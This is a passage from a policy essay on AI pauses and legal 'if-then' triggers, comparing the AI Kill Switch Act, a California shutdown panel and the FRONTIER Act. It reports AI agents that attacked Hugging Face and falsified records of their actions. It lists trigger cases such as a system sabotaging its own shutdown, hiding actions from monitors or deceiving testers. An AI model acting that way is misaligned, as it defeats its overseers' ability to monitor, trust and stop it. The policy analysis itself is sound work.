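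Advocates of a halt can reply that a treaty looks unrealistic partly because experts keep telling politicians it is. Politics did move quickly after April. Sanders and Casar introduced their ban, and by November Crowell & Moring saw bipartisan support for proposals ranging from mandatory kill switches to bans on superintelligence. But the firm thought divided government made the scope and timing of any new laws uncertain, and Congress is still a long way from approving a halt.

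A campaign for a halt could also produce a worse policy than its supporters wanted. The LessWrong forum post *contra leicht on ai pauses* debates the concern that coalition politics would make a unilateral pause very attractive. If only one country pauses, less cautious developers elsewhere can catch up. Progress may also jump when the pause ends, because chips and research methods will have improved in the meantime. A pause may still be right if a model looks likely to cause a catastrophe, but these risks are a reason to prefer one that several countries can verify.

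A reader of Bullock's article liked the separation between building the capacity to act and deciding when to use it, but thought the decision would be harder. Even if a government has excellent information, each new warning can restart the same argument if nobody has agreed what would justify a halt.

### Rules that take effect at a trigger

One possible answer is to agree on the response before the warning arrives. Winter and Bullock recommend "if-then commitments", rules that take effect only when a stated condition is met. Someone who doubts that AI will become dangerous can accept such a rule because it may never apply, while someone who expects danger gets a promise of action. In the earlier calculation, a good trigger rule would provide authority and save time. If it raised the chance of acting in time from 0.5 to 0.8, the best total would rise from 36% to 58%.

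AI companies have used triggers in their own policies for years. *We're Not Ready*, a post by an early promoter of such policies who is married to Anthropic's president, discusses how the policies relate to calls for a pause. But a company can rewrite its own conditions, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause. Legislators have therefore proposed putting triggers into law.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | California panel's proposal | FRONTIER Act |
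|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security | State officials | Secretary of Commerce |
| Trigger | A listed incident, such as a system sabotaging its own shutdown | Compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| Main limits | Order must be proportionate | Least restrictive measure, with review by a court | Expiry dates, and a hearing if the developer asks |

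The House's AI Kill Switch Act has the most specific list of triggers. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that they include a system hiding its actions from monitors, pursuing a goal its developer never intended, or causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in losses through unintended behaviour. Officials could start by ordering the company to limit access or reduce computing power, and move to a full shutdown if the danger required it. The company would carry out the order itself, so the government would not get direct access to its servers.

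The agents that attacked Hugging Face would probably have met one of these conditions, since some of them falsified records of their actions. The federal threshold is much clearer on this than the state laws' "materially increased catastrophic risk". But as Anadolu describes it, the bill covers systems that a company offers to outside users and that bring in at least $500 million a year. The model behind most of the attack was an unreleased research prototype, so the bill might not have covered it, even though the attack inspired the bill and was the clearest warning of 2026.

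California's panel would rely more on officials' judgment. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, a shutdown order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it, and officials would have to withdraw it when the danger passed. The state would then investigate what had happened. Relying on judgment helps with dangers that nobody listed in advance, but it also gives officials more room to act on weak evidence or against a company they dislike, which will concern people who fear concentrated power.

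All these emergency powers apply late, after an incident or when a catastrophe is imminent. A trigger based on what a system can do would apply earlier. The rule that OpenAI's leaders proposed in November would work this way, because it would require safeguards to be demonstrated before each capability threshold. For example, a law could forbid a company from letting an AI system design its successor until independent testers had checked that they could detect sabotage and shut the system down.

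A capability trigger needs a test that the system can't fool and a threshold that the company can't set for itself, and it has to take effect while people can still stop the system. Someone who thinks a system could deceive its testers at any time would set the threshold below today's best models, so the rule would amount to a halt.
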